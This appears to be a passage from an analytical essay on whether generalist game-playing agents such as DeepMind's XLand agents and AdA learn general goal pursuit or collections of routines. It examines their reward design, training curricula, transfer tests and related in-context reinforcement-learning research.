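However, the change may be harder than the formula suggests, because the agent may not treat g as a goal to pursue. It might use g only to select one of its routines, and fixing g would then produce a machine that repeats that routine. Carlsmith also describes "messy" goal-directedness, in which a system's goals don't separate cleanly from its subgoals, abilities and beliefs. Fixing the input of a messy system could have unintended effects. The content of the goal matters too. An XLand agent whose permanent goal was to hold a purple sphere would have no obvious use for anything outside its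 arena.

Some critics argue that we should examine the whole system, not just the network. A language model might have no goals of its own and only answer questions about what to do next, but it may run inside a *harness*, a program that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. If the harness repeatedly prompts the model for ways to bring about the same outcome, the combined system can pursue that outcome persistently, even if the model would answer prompts about a different goal just as readily.

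*The Resource Frame* says Drexler's opponents must show that every sufficiently capable system becomes a dangerous autonomous agent, whereas Drexler only has to show that some designs avoid this. That is fair if the question is whether safe designs are possible. But Ngo and colleagues are predicting what developers will build and what training will tend to produce, and the existence of a safer design doesn't refute that prediction.

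### Where the three readings disagree

Few of these writers make predictions specifically about game-playing agents, so most entries in the table below are inferences from their arguments. Here, "general goal pursuit" means that the network itself searches for ways to reach outcomes, whether or not it has goals of its own. An agent could therefore fit both this definition and the supplied-goals view.

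| Point of disagreement | General goal pursuit | Separate skills | Competence at supplied goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to new tasks | Extends to tasks that need unfamiliar methods | Good near the training tasks, with sharp drops where no routine fits | Extends to new goals if they come in a form the agent can interpret |
| Learning a task while acting | The agent investigates hidden rules and uses what it finds | The agent tries familiar routines until one works | The agent explores in order to carry out its current goal |
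| Interference between tasks | Tasks often help each other, because they share a search procedure | Unrelated tasks compete for the same weights | No firm prediction; it depends on which skills the tasks share |
| Imitation against reward | Reward favours goal pursuit more directly, because it depends on results | Both build routines; reward selects the more successful ones | Both can teach an agent to follow a goal input without giving it an own goal |
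| Long horizons | The agent keeps to a goal and finds ways round setbacks | Mistakes accumulate once a task outlasts the practised routines | The agent keeps to a goal for as long as its input or harness maintains it |
| The language model's share | The model does the planning, and can do it in different harnesses | The model supplies patterns from human text, which work less well in unfamiliar games | The model supplies the means, while the prompt and harness supply the goal |
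| Response to a changed instruction | The agent switches, unless it has an own goal that conflicts with the new instruction | The agent switches between practised instructions but is unreliable with new ones | The agent drops the old goal; with no instruction, it steers towards nothing in particular |
| Internal planning | The network represents outcomes and uses predictions about them to choose actions | The network mostly links situations to responses | The network may or may not plan; any planning depends on the goal input |
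| Effect of more varied training | More reliance on search, and perhaps broad goals of the agent's own | More routines and fewer gaps between them | A wider range of goals that users can supply |

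## Whether skill carries over to new tasks in XLand

People who see general goal pursuit in generalist agents expect the agents' skill to carry over to tasks that need unfamiliar methods, while those who see separate skills expect it to drop sharply on such tasks. DeepMind's 2021 XLand experiment tested this on thousands of generated tasks and 42 hand-made ones, none of which the agents had seen in training. The agents did very well on the generated tasks. The hand-made tasks are more informative because many need something that came up rarely or never in training.

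### From goal to reward

An XLand episode lasts 900 time steps, or two minutes at normal speed. Each player has one of two kinds of gadget. One freezes an object in place for five seconds. The other removes an object or player for three seconds, then returns it to where it started.

Goals use four relations. *Near* means within one metre, *on* means touching a floor of a particular colour, *holding* means gripping an object with a beam, and *seeing* means having something in the player's field of view. Applied to nine objects, two players and five floor colours, these relations give 212 basic conditions, each either true (1) or false (0) at any moment.

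A goal joins conditions with "and" to make an option, and joins options with "or". Stooke and colleagues compute the reward by taking the lowest value within each option and then the highest value across the options. For example, a goal might be to hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow sphere, or to see the opponent and have the opponent not holding the yellow sphere. The reward at each step is then

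r = max[min(P, Y), min(S, 1 − H)]

where P is 1 if the agent is holding the purple sphere, Y is 1 if it is near the yellow sphere, S is 1 if it sees the opponent, and H is 1 if the opponent is holding the yellow sphere. An episode might go like this:

| Situation | P | Y | S | H | First option | Second option | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent carries the purple sphere down a corridor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
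| It comes within a metre of the yellow sphere | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| It drops the purple sphere | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The opponent walks into view | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The opponent picks up the yellow sphere | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the second situation lasted 200 steps and the fourth lasted 100, the agent would earn 300 before discounting, out of a possible 900.

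The agent doesn't observe these rewards, so it has to use the camera image and its sense of what it is holding to judge whether its goal is currently met. DeepMind's announcement describes the goal as text, but the network receives a grid of codes for the conditions and how they combine. A commenter on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an online summary of the work, warns that the achievement is easy to overestimate if you think of this as language. The experiment tests whether agents can act on new combinations of familiar conditions, which is easier than understanding a new kind of instruction.

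The designers also built some knowledge about goals into the network. One module separately estimates how much reward each option for satisfying the goal would bring, and steers the network towards the most promising one. The network also learns to predict which of its goal's conditions are true, using correct answers supplied during training. In one test, an agent with a black pyramid was heading for an orange floor, where placing the pyramid would have satisfied its goal. It saw a yellow sphere on the way and put the pyramid next to that instead, which satisfied another option. The agent was weighing up alternatives, but programmers had built in the means of comparing them, as they had with AlphaZero's search. The module that estimates rewards may also help the agent to switch when an experimenter changes its goal mid-episode.

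### The training loop

Training on randomly chosen tasks works badly in XLand. An agent early in training gets no reward on most hard tasks, and if the reward never varies, the learning algorithm can't distinguish good actions from bad ones. The team therefore filtered the tasks. Before an agent trained on a task, the agent and a policy that acted at random each attempted it ten times. The team kept the task only if the agent rarely scored high, the agent usually beat the random policy by some margin, and the random policy did badly.

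Under the example thresholds Stooke and colleagues give, a task would qualify only if the random policy averaged below 5, the agent beat the random policy by at least 2 in all ten attempts, and the agent never scored above 450. As the agent improves, easy tasks drop out and harder ones qualify. By the later stages the filter was selecting more competitive games with stronger opponents and fewer alternative ways to earn reward, although it was not explicitly set up to favour any of these.

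The thresholds also changed. The team trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds, and periodically compared pairs of them on a separate set of validation tasks. If one agent did at least as well as the other on every measure, and clearly better overall, its weights and thresholds replaced the other's, with small random changes to the thresholds. In the later generations, these measures were the agents' scores at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of tasks, so an agent couldn't win by doing very well on a few games and poorly on the rest.

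This process ran five times, producing five generations. Each new generation started with untrained networks. For only its first four billion steps, it learned partly by *distillation*, which pushed its action probabilities towards those of the best agent from the previous generation. The best agents from earlier generations also served as opponents and partners.

The first two generations had an unusual reward, which Stooke and colleagues call *self reward-play*. An agent earned reward for making its goal true, then for making it false again, and so on without a reset. If the goal was to have a purple sphere near a yellow cube, the agent would earn 1 for bringing them together and another 1 for separating them. The formula is simply the size of the change in the ordinary reward:

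r′ₜ = |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|

Under the ordinary reward, an agent that moves things around risks spoiling a state that was already earning reward, especially because it can't observe the reward. Self reward-play removes this reason for leaving things alone. After two generations, the agents could get some reward on 91% of the test tasks but scored low on many of them. The last three generations used the ordinary reward and improved the scores.

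By the end of training, each fifth-generation agent had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. This added up to 200 billion time steps, which would take roughly 850 years at normal speed.

To find out which parts of this process mattered, the team removed them and trained again. Without the task filter, the score at the 10th percentile of tasks fell by about 65%. Removing the population lowered it by about 20%, and replacing the goal module with a simpler design as well lowered it by about another 30%. Early in training, after 16 billion steps, agents that started from scratch with the full method got some reward on 84% of tasks, while those without the filter or self reward-play had learned nothing useful.

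This complicates the premise that training will produce a general search procedure once the tasks are varied enough. XLand offered the same enormous variety with or without the filter, but the agents did much worse without it. Variety seems to help only if the learner meets the tasks in a workable order. Developers can arrange that, as DeepMind did, but they have to do it in addition to varying the tasks. The ablations also measure only how well the agents performed, so they can't show whether the filter helped them acquire a search procedure or just more routines.

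### What it means to score any reward

The generated test set had 1,678 combinations of a world and a game, each tested with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. The final agent got some reward on 95% of them. The researchers examined the rest and concluded that even a human could not have solved them. Most required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. In one, a physics bug had put the target out of reach.

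That result is weaker than it sounds, because an agent counts as having scored if it earns reward on just one step out of 900. In the hand-made task Stay Where You Spawn, an agent can score by doing nothing. In another, Stop Rolling, a purple sphere starts at the top of a slope, and the agent earns reward whenever the sphere is neither touching the floor at the bottom nor in the agent's grip. The best fourth-generation agent kept picking the sphere up and dropping it, earning reward only while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked its way down, often pinning it against a wall for the rest of the episode. Both agents count as having scored, but only the fifth-generation agent solved the problem.

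The 100% figure shows that the agent was never completely helpless across thousands of unfamiliar combinations of goals and terrain. That is a real achievement, since agents that have memorised their training levels often fail outright on new ones. But the figure doesn't show how the agent got its reward, or whether it could do so reliably. A goal such as seeing a black cube could be met by chance while the agent wandered about.

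The size of the scores is better evidence. Stooke and colleagues divided each score by that of the best mixture of agents they had trained for the same goal. The final agent's median was 112% and its 10th percentile was 82%, so it scored at least 82% on about nine tasks in ten. Luck could hardly explain results this consistent. At the end of the second generation, the median was 79% and the 10th percentile was 23%.

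However, the benchmark consists of other trained agents, so 112% does not mean that the agent beat people or came close to perfect play. The hand-made tasks allow a rough comparison with perfect play. No policy can earn more than 900 on them, and the agent averaged 585, so it earned at least 65% of the best possible score.

### How new the test games were

The team rejected any training world that matched a test world, and any training game that matched a test game, even if the games matched only after swapping the objects' colours. As their appendix describes it, the rule for games would still allow a training game that differed from a test game in a single condition. The training and test goals also drew on the same 212 conditions. So the generated tests mostly measure whether an agent can handle new combinations of things it has already practised.

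Hide and seek, which DeepMind's announcement highlights, was less new to the seeker than it seems. The agents had never played it, but in XLand the seeker's goal is just to see the other player, and Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had this goal in training, paired with other goals for the opponent. Since an agent receives only its own goal, the seeker's goal input was identical to one it had already met. The difference was that the opponent was now trying to stay out of sight.

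Capture the flag is similar. In the hand-made set's version, the agent's goal is to have two cubes touching the floor of its own base, while its opponent wants them on a different floor. For the agent, the game is a pair of "on" conditions and an opponent who gets in the way, rather than the new set of rules its name suggests.

The agents still had to deal with these opponents, and training on other games clearly helped. The researchers took 13 saved versions of the final agent from different points in its training and played every version against every other at hide and seek in 1,000 worlds. Later versions were better at both roles, even though none had trained on the game or against any of the others. The fourth generation's best agent tended to stand still once it could see the hider and lost sight of it when the hider moved, while the fifth generation's best agent followed the hider closely.

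This is a good demonstration of transfer. It fits the separate-skills view fairly well, because an agent that has learned to chase and dodge in thousands of other games already has routines it can use in hide and seek. It fits less well with the strictest version of that view, in which each routine is tied to one narrow task.

At least one habit carried over to a game where it brought no clear benefit. An agent could satisfy its goal by moving either of two equally distant spheres to a particular floor, but the other player wanted one of them. As training went on, agents increasingly chose the sphere that the other player didn't want, although this did not necessarily improve their average scores in that game. A tendency learned in more competitive games would explain this more naturally than a fresh calculation of how to get the most reward. This is weak evidence for such a tendency, though,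 because agents that had not yet learned to avoid conflict did worse as their opponents became better trained.

### Experimenting with cubes and ramps

People who see general goal pursuit in these agents are most interested in what the agents did when no familiar method worked. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI alignment research, described them in the headline of its issue on the result as agents that "know how to experiment".

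In one hand-made puzzle, the agent had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple cube while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. The solution is to line them up with purple in the middle. The agent first brought all three together, which put the black and yellow cubes too close. It then looked at the arrangement and moved the cubes repeatedly. About 50 seconds into the episode, it found a working arrangement by chance, inspected it and stopped.

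The stopping is more significant than the shuffling because the agent had no reward signal to show that it had succeeded, so it had to compare what it saw with its goal. An agent that kept changing the world until its goal was true, and then left it alone, would count as pursuing a goal by its behaviour, even if its method was little better than trial and error. But the agent had extra help in training, where its network learned from the correct answers to predict whether each condition was true. Its internal estimate of future reward also reportedly stayed low after it found the solution, so it may not have been sure that it had succeeded.

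In the more dramatic ramp example, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor, with no ramp leading up to it. The situation was new to the agent because the world generator never produced such worlds in training. The agent walked around the obstacle and began throwing objects about. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place with its gadget and walked up it to the pyramid.

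Stooke and colleagues offer two explanations for the throwing. The agent might have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or it might move things around when it doesn't know what to do. Under either explanation, it did not set out to build a ramp. Freezing the slab and climbing it looks more purposeful, and the agent's estimate of future reward rose sharply once the pyramid came into view beyond the slab. It may have recognised a useful accident and exploited it, which takes less foresight than planning a ramp but more than acting at random.

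DeepMind also published videos in which agents reached the same pyramid in different ways, so the success was not a one-off, but a handful of successful episodes can't show how much was luck. A better test would be to compare the agent with one that threw objects at random and climbed whatever it could. Another would be to remove the slab just after it landed and see whether the agent tried to put it back. An agent that understood what the slab was for should put it back much faster than it first got it into position.

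The agents' training may also explain the experimenting more simply. For two generations, self reward-play had directly rewarded them for changing the world until their goal became true, then changing it again. Each later generation began by imitating the one before, so a habit of moving objects around when stuck could have been passed down even if nothing in the network reasoned about what an experiment might reveal. This is an inference from the method that the researchers did not test, but they do suggest that the shuffling may be a general fallback for when the agent doesn't understand what to do. Such a fallback would still be useful on a very wide range of tasks, so the most general thing the agents learned may have been a routine.

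### Where the agents failed

The final agent never scored on six of the 42 hand-made tasks. Three involved leading or herding another player, two required using objects as tools, and one required reaching a cube that the agent could see but not walk to directly.

In one of the tool-use tasks, the agent needed to build a ramp across a chasm to reach its target. Instead, it walked into the chasm and was trapped there for the rest of the episode. The training worlds contained no inescapable regions, and the researchers suggest that the agents had come to assume they could not get trapped. The failure does not show that the agents couldn't plan, since a careful planner that had only ever seen places with exits might make the same mistake. But the agent had clearly relied on a regularity that held across all of XLand's varied training worlds. Unlike AdA, it also kept no memory from one attempt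 to the next, so it could not learn from the fall.

The agents also failed when they had to build several ramps to climb through several floors. This counts against the more generous reading of the single ramp, that the agent understood a slab could bridge two levels. An agent that understood this should sometimes manage to do it twice, although the second ramp would take more time and more objects. If the agent depended on a lucky throw, needing several ramps would make success far less likely. For example, if an agent got a usable ramp in one episode out of five and each attempt were independent, it would get three in a row in only one episode out of 125.

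The failure to lead another player is perhaps the most revealing. In the task Make Follow, the other player's policy is to follow the agent, and the agent earns reward when that player stands on a particular floor, so the agent only has to walk there. But it can't observe the other player's goal, so it would first have to notice that it is being followed, perhaps by moving around and watching what happens. It never did this, although the experiment is much simpler than the 50 seconds of cube shuffling it would do.

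This result would be surprising if the agent had a general procedure for finding out how to reach its goal, but a collection of habits for handling objects would easily explain it. The training filter may also have contributed. It let an agent train on a task only if the agent already did better than a random policy, so tasks that depended on leading someone would have kept being filtered out until the agent found a way to do them by chance.

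### Learning the failed tasks with a little more training

The researchers also gave the final agent a short period of extra training, or *fine-tuning*, on individual hand-made tasks, with 100 million steps on each and no task filter or population. They compared it with a network trained from scratch for the same number of steps. If 900 is taken as the maximum score, the network trained from scratch averaged at least 9% of the maximum and scored nothing on most of the tasks. The original agent averaged 39% before fine-tuning and 77% after.

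Stooke and colleagues report an average improvement of 340% from fine-tuning, although going from 39% to 77% only nearly doubles the score. Both figures can be right if 340% is the average of the percentage increases on individual tasks. For instance, if one score rises from 50 to 500 and another from 600 to 700, the average increase is 458%, but the total rises by only 85%. The 340% figure is probably so high because the agent scored very little on some tasks before fine-tuning.

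The extra training lasted 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes on DeepMind's computers and was 0.05% of the training the agent had already had. That is about 111,000 episodes, which would take a person five months of continuous play. This is fast for reinforcement learning but very slow compared with a person learning a new game.

Fine-tuning fixed one of the failures, and the agent then consistently led the follower to the right floor in the easier version of Make Follow. Its earlier training must have given it abilities that made the new task much easier to learn. Those could be just skills in seeing and moving around, which a network starting from scratch has to learn before it can find any reward, or they could include a general ability to pursue goals. The improvement doesn't favour either explanation. It does show that the agent could physically do the task all along, but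 at first couldn't discover within a single two-minute episode that the other player would follow.

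## Whether agents learn to work out a task as they act

Unlike the 2021 XLand agents, AdA keeps its memory from one attempt at a task to the next, and it improves at unfamiliar tasks within minutes without any change to its weights. It seems to be investigating hidden rules, as people who see general goal pursuit in such agents would predict. A more modest explanation is that AdA was trained on a huge family of similar tasks and is working out which member of that family it faces.

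### How a network can learn with fixed weights

Suppose a slot machine has two arms. One pays out with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and a coin toss before each episode decides which is which. A network without memory can average no more than one payout every two pulls, the same as choosing arms at random.

A network with memory can do better. At the start, the probability that the left arm is the better one is 0.5. If the agent pulls left and gets a payout, Bayes's rule raises it to

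(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A second payout from the left arm raises the probability that it is the better arm to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94. If the third pull fails, the probability drops back to 0.8. The network only has to store a running count that goes up by one when a result favours the left arm and down by one when a result favours the right. Pulling whichever arm the count favours is the best possible policy. Nobody has to program this in, because policies that keep the count earn more reward and training moves the weights towards them. If the left arm were always the better one, training would only produce a habit of pulling left.

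Researchers call this kind of training *meta-reinforcement learning*. It slowly changes the weights over many tasks, so that the agent can use its memory to learn quickly within a single task. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting behaviour *in-context reinforcement learning*, in which an agent solves new tasks by using its history, without changing its weights.

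The count works so well because it relies on facts about this family of slot machines. The arms never swapped odds during training. If they did so after the count had reached ten in favour of the left arm, an agent using the count would pull the wrong arm about 17 more times before the count returned to zero.

Other slot machines also call for exploration. Suppose the left arm is known to pay out with probability 0.6, while the right arm pays out with probability 0.8 or 0.2, each equally likely. An agent with one pull remaining should choose the left arm, but an agent with twenty should try the right arm first, because what it learns can guide its later pulls.

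### Comparing networks with an ideal learner

A *Bayes-optimal* agent starts with the correct probability of each task, updates those probabilities correctly, and chooses the actions with the highest expected return, including the value of what it might learn. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared small recurrent networks with this ideal on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, chosen to be simple enough to calculate the ideal behaviour exactly.

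The trained networks made predictions almost indistinguishable from the ideal ones, and on the bandits they earned almost the same reward. Training used episodes of 20 steps, but in the examples shown the networks also did well over 30 steps.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the two kinds of agent's memories by training another network to translate each agent's memory states into the other's. The ideal agent could reproduce a trained network's computation very closely, but the reverse was less accurate. They suspect this is because the trained networks store unnecessary detail. For instance, a network might store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently, although both give the same evidence about the coin. The memory comparison is weaker evidence than the behaviour, because on the bandits even untrained networks' memory states were easy to translate.

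Mikulik and colleagues warn that a trained network may not match the ideal policy on harder tasks, because it may be unable to represent that policy or training may not find it.

### AdA and the hidden rules

AdA faces a much harder version of the same problem. In one hand-made task, Wrong Pair Disappears, its goal is to hold a black cube, but there isn't one at the start. Under two rules hidden from the agent, combining the right objects creates the cube and combining the wrong ones destroys objects the agent needs.

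AdA always receives its goal, its latest reward, the time left and the number of attempts left. It may also receive all, some or none of the content of the rules. Even when a rule is completely hidden, the input marks that it exists, so AdA has to find out what the rule is but not whether there is one.

Each attempt, or *trial*, lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets. During training, AdA got one to six trials per task. A generator built the training tasks by choosing a goal, adding a chain of one to four rules needed to reach it, and adding irrelevant objects and dead-end rules. Triggering rules indiscriminately could make the goal impossible to reach.

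In Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA tried various combinations in the first trial or two. After finding one that worked, it collected the right objects more directly in later trials. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes this as "hypothesis-driven exploration". But a simpler routine of combining objects until something works, then repeating what worked, could produce much the same behaviour. Telling hypothesis testing apart from this routine would require tasks in which one result rules out several untried combinations.

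The team also tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks it had not trained on. Its score was its reward in the last trial divided by the reward of a copy that had trained further on the test tasks. More trials improved the score on over 80% of the tasks, and the biggest gain came from adding a second trial. On its first trial, AdA did as well as an agent trained only on single trials.

### The comparison with people

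The team recruited 100 people to play 30 hand-made tasks after they had practised on 23 others. Experimenters cannot wipe a person's memory, so each player did each task only once, with a set number of trials between one and eight. Median scores rose with more trials for both AdA and the players, and AdA's rose at least as steeply as the players'. Players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

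AdA adapts to a new XLand task about as fast as a person does, but only after far more preparation. Its main training run lasted 100 billion steps, or roughly 420 years at normal speed.

AdA and the players also failed on different tasks. Some players solved Spacer Tool, where touching or lifting either of two objects destroys it, so the player has to push them together with a third. AdA could not, and the team notes that using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand. AdA solved a version of Small Workstation that the players could not. All the rules were visible in that version, and the hard part was probably handling eight objects near the edge of a plateau.

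### What AdA needed in order to adapt

Whether agents adapted depended heavily on their kind of memory. A standard recurrent network, which compresses its whole past into one fixed-size state, failed to adapt in these 3D worlds. Adding *attention*, which lets a network retrieve particular stored moments, gave it most of the performance of the best design, a transformer.

Agents also did much better when their training tasks were selected by either of two methods than when they met tasks at random. One method was a filter like the one used for the 2021 agents. The other kept returning to tasks where AdA's predictions of its reward in the last trial were most wrong. Large networks also needed a trained agent to imitate early on. After 22 billion steps, a transformer with 265 million weights did worse than one with 23 million if both had started from scratch, but better if both had spent the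 first four billion steps partly imitating a trained agent of the smaller size.

With a teacher, scores rose steadily as the transformer grew from 6 million to 265 million weights, and larger networks helped most when the agent had many trials. Each network in these comparisons received the same number of training steps. When the team instead gave each network the same total computation, scores peaked at about 57 million weights. Inefficient code for choosing actions may partly explain the peak, because larger networks still had an advantage when the team counted only the computation used for learning.

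Longer memory also helped, up to the longest tested, which could in theory reach back 4,200 steps. Agents trained on at most six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials. Those trained on up to 24 kept improving for longer, especially with a longer memory, in episodes that could last over half an hour.

Increasing the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also raised scores, and it helped the larger of two networks more. The team suggests that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool. Varied terrain seemed to matter too. In another experiment, the team used a single empty room but kept the number of tasks the same by varying where the objects started. Scores then fell as networks grew beyond 42 million weights, whereas with varied terrain they kept rising up to at least 75 million. The two sets of agents had different teachers, so the terrain may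 not explain the whole difference.

One result suggests a limit to how far ahead AdA plans when it explores. An ideal agent that knows it has seven more trials might accept a worse first trial to gain information, but AdA's first-trial scores were almost identical whether it had one trial or eight. This may be the best policy for these tasks, or training may have discouraged the sacrifice by rewarding every trial and discounting later rewards.

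In one task, AdA had to reach a yellow cube, visible from the start, by taking the path on the right. It tended to go to a black cube on the left instead, even though its input named the yellow one. It did better after a demonstration in which an expert controlled its body for the first trial. AdA had never trained with demonstrations, which means its memory could use a new source of information. It was less successful with longer tasks, usually remembering only some of the rules when the solution involved three or more.

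### Learning from recordings

Agents can also acquire in-context learning without earning any reward in training. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, first trained separate agents on many tasks and recorded everything they did, from their first attempts to their final skill. They then trained one transformer to predict each recorded action from the history before it. This is ordinary imitation, except that the recorded agents improve over time, so the transformer has to predict their improvement to predict their actions well.

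In their Dark Room task, an agent has 20 steps to find a goal square in a nine-by-nine grid. It can see its own position but not the goal, and it receives a reward of 1 when it is on the goal square. The transformer learned to find the square and return to it in later episodes. In a harder version with an invisible key and door, it performed almost perfectly, although its training data covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible tasks. A network trained only on expert recordings, an approach similar to Gato's, mostly failed to explore. When the researchers gave both networks a mediocre player's history to start from, the expert-trained one stayed near that level, while the other improved until it was nearly optimal.

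The method needs a memory that covers several episodes, and Laskin and colleagues found that two to four were necessary in Dark Room.

One sceptical reader online doubted that "in-context reinforcement learning" was the right description of these experiments. The doubt is reasonable. In Dark Room, for example, an agent could do well by wandering until it finds a reward and then returning to that square.

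A test on a ten-armed bandit gives stronger evidence that an agent can learn a task as it acts. The odd-numbered arms were usually the good ones in training, but the even-numbered arms were in the test. The transformer still learned almost as well as the algorithm it had imitated, and better than a network trained by meta-reinforcement learning. It probably outperformed that network because the imitated algorithm treats all arms alike, whereas training for reward encourages a network to learn that odd arms are usually better.

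Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an alternative called the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. It receives a set of past interactions with a task and learns to predict the best action in a given situation. Its training data must therefore include the right answers, but need not include a record of an agent learning. The trained network nevertheless explores when it acts for itself. This apparent curiosity can come from accurate uncertainty about the right answer. In the two-armed bandit, for example, if the evidence gives the left arm a 0.8 probability of being better, a well-trained predictor gives "left" a probability of 0.8. An agent that picks actions with these probabilities will try the right arm one time in five, and less often as the evidence builds up.

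### How many tasks are enough

All these networks improve with experience, but they could be recognising a task they trained on rather than working out a new one. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, tested for this difference using pictures of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the pictures in a different way and shuffled the labels. The transformer saw a series of labelled examples and had to label the next picture.

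When the network was trained on few tasks, it memorised them and gained nothing from the examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it was facing, so it improved on those tasks but not on new ones. It learned new tasks from their examples only when it was trained on at least 8,192 tasks. It could then label pictures of clothing with 62% accuracy after 99 examples, although it had trained only on digits. Its accuracy on a set of colour photographs was 19%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

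Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found a similar threshold in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using a problem where they could calculate both the memorising and the general solution. Each task was to work out a hidden rule y = wx from noisy examples, where w is a list of eight numbers.

With a single number the difference is easy to see. Suppose the training tasks have slopes of 1 and 3, and a new task has a slope of 5. The memorising solution gives each training slope wᵢ a weight proportional to

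exp(−Σ(y − wᵢx)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, and takes the weighted average. The general solution, ridge regression, estimates the slope directly as Σxy / (Σx² + σ²). With σ² = 0.25 and the examples (1, 5) and (2, 10), the memorising solution answers 3.00 and the general one 4.76. More examples would bring the general solution closer to 5, while the memorising one would stay at 3.

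In the full problem, the threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training on the same tasks moved the network towards memorising if the number of tasks was below the threshold, and towards the general solution if it was above. To solve new tasks, the network had to perform slightly below the best possible level on its training tasks. Mikulik and colleagues' networks did not have this trade-off, because every episode drew a new task from a continuous range. Raventós and colleagues also found that larger networks needed more tasks to cross the threshold, which fits AdA's larger gains from a bigger task pool.

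Later work suggests that the threshold may not be permanent. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that networks trained on more tasks than the threshold still moved closer to the memorising solution as training continued, and predicts that very long training would probably lead them to adopt it. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that a network can memorise some of its training tasks but not others. The threshold also varies between settings. In a simplified mathematical model, *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) found that error on new tasks rose during training with 10 tasks but fell steadily with 100.

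The spread of the tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats each regression task as a direction in space, and trains networks only on directions within a set angle of one pole. The networks could solve tasks near the opposite pole only once that angle reached about 120 degrees, which in three dimensions covers three quarters of all directions. A billion tasks from a narrow region might therefore be less useful than far fewer from a wide one. AdA's training pool is enormous, but nobody has similarly measured how much of the space of possible games it covers.

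### Tests outside the training family

*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that memorised tasks cannot explain a network's improvement on tasks drastically different from those in training, and that the only plausible explanation is that the network runs some reinforcement-learning process as it acts. This argument is strong when the tasks really are that different, but when they are only moderately different, the network could instead be identifying the most similar task in a family it knows. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) draws a similar distinction for networks that predict how an environment will behave. In its cart-pole and navigation experiments, networks needed both varied training environments and a long enough history to learn a new environment rather than recognise a familiar one.

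Many tests labelled "out of distribution" stay close to training. In *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025), for example, a simulated running robot trains at lower target speeds and is tested at higher ones. The method outperforms those it is compared with, but the paper attributes this to the movement skills and physics that the tasks share.

Broader tests have given more mixed results. *Vintix* (2025) scaled up Algorithm Distillation to 87 tasks, including many simulated robots. The agent improved somewhat by trial and error but could not handle significantly new tasks. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a version of the Decision-Pretrained Transformer on hundreds of tasks. It reports clear gains on held-out tasks, so the earlier failure was not a fixed limit of in-context learning.

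*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a language model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and tests it on held-out games that differ even more from the training games, such as Mastermind and Maze. The model's pretraining text may have described the test games, however, so success does not necessarily come from learning during play.

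On this evidence, AdA is best described as a very good learner within a large family of tasks. Its 1,000 generated test tasks came from the same generator as its training tasks, and it failed at Spacer Tool, which needed something the generator almost never produced. AdA may still be pursuing goals, since an agent that tries another combination when one fails, and repeats the one that works, is steering towards an outcome by different means. But the bandit agent also does this in a small way, using only a count. Improvement on tasks like those it trained on is therefore weak evidence that a network has a general procedure for reaching goals.

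### Finding the means and finding the goal

These agents also have to find out different things.

| Agent | Goal | Rules of the world | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand agents (2021) | Shown | The same in every task | Not shown |
| AdA | Shown | Vary; shown, partly hidden or fully hidden | Shown |
| Algorithm Distillation in Dark Room | Hidden | The same in every task | Shown |
| Networks on bandits | Hidden | The same kind of bandit in every episode | Shown |

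AdA is given the goal of holding a black cube and has to discover how to make one. The Dark Room agent can already move around but has to discover which square to go to, with reward taking the place of an instruction. If an experimenter moved the reward, a successful agent would eventually go somewhere else. Its target changes from task to task, but it still tends to return to where it has received reward.

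It is harder to tell what guides AdA, because its displayed goal and its reward always coincide, as they did for the 2021 agents. An experimenter could separate the two by telling AdA to hold a yellow cube while rewarding it for holding a black one. AdA would be following the displayed goal if it kept fetching yellow cubes trial after trial, and the reward if it switched to black ones.

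## Whether tasks help or hinder one another in one network

A bigger pool of training tasks helped AdA, but extra tasks can also hurt performance. *Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) notes that training an agent on several tasks together often makes it worse at each of them, an effect researchers call *negative transfer*.

Interference between tasks seems to be evidence that they rely on separate routines that compete for the network's weights rather than on one shared search procedure, but tasks can also interfere for reasons that have little to do with what the network is learning.

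### Conflicting gradients

A task's *gradient* is the direction of change in the network's weights that increases the task's loss fastest. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two tasks' gradients conflicting if their dot product is negative. In that case, a small step against one task's gradient improves that task but harms the other.

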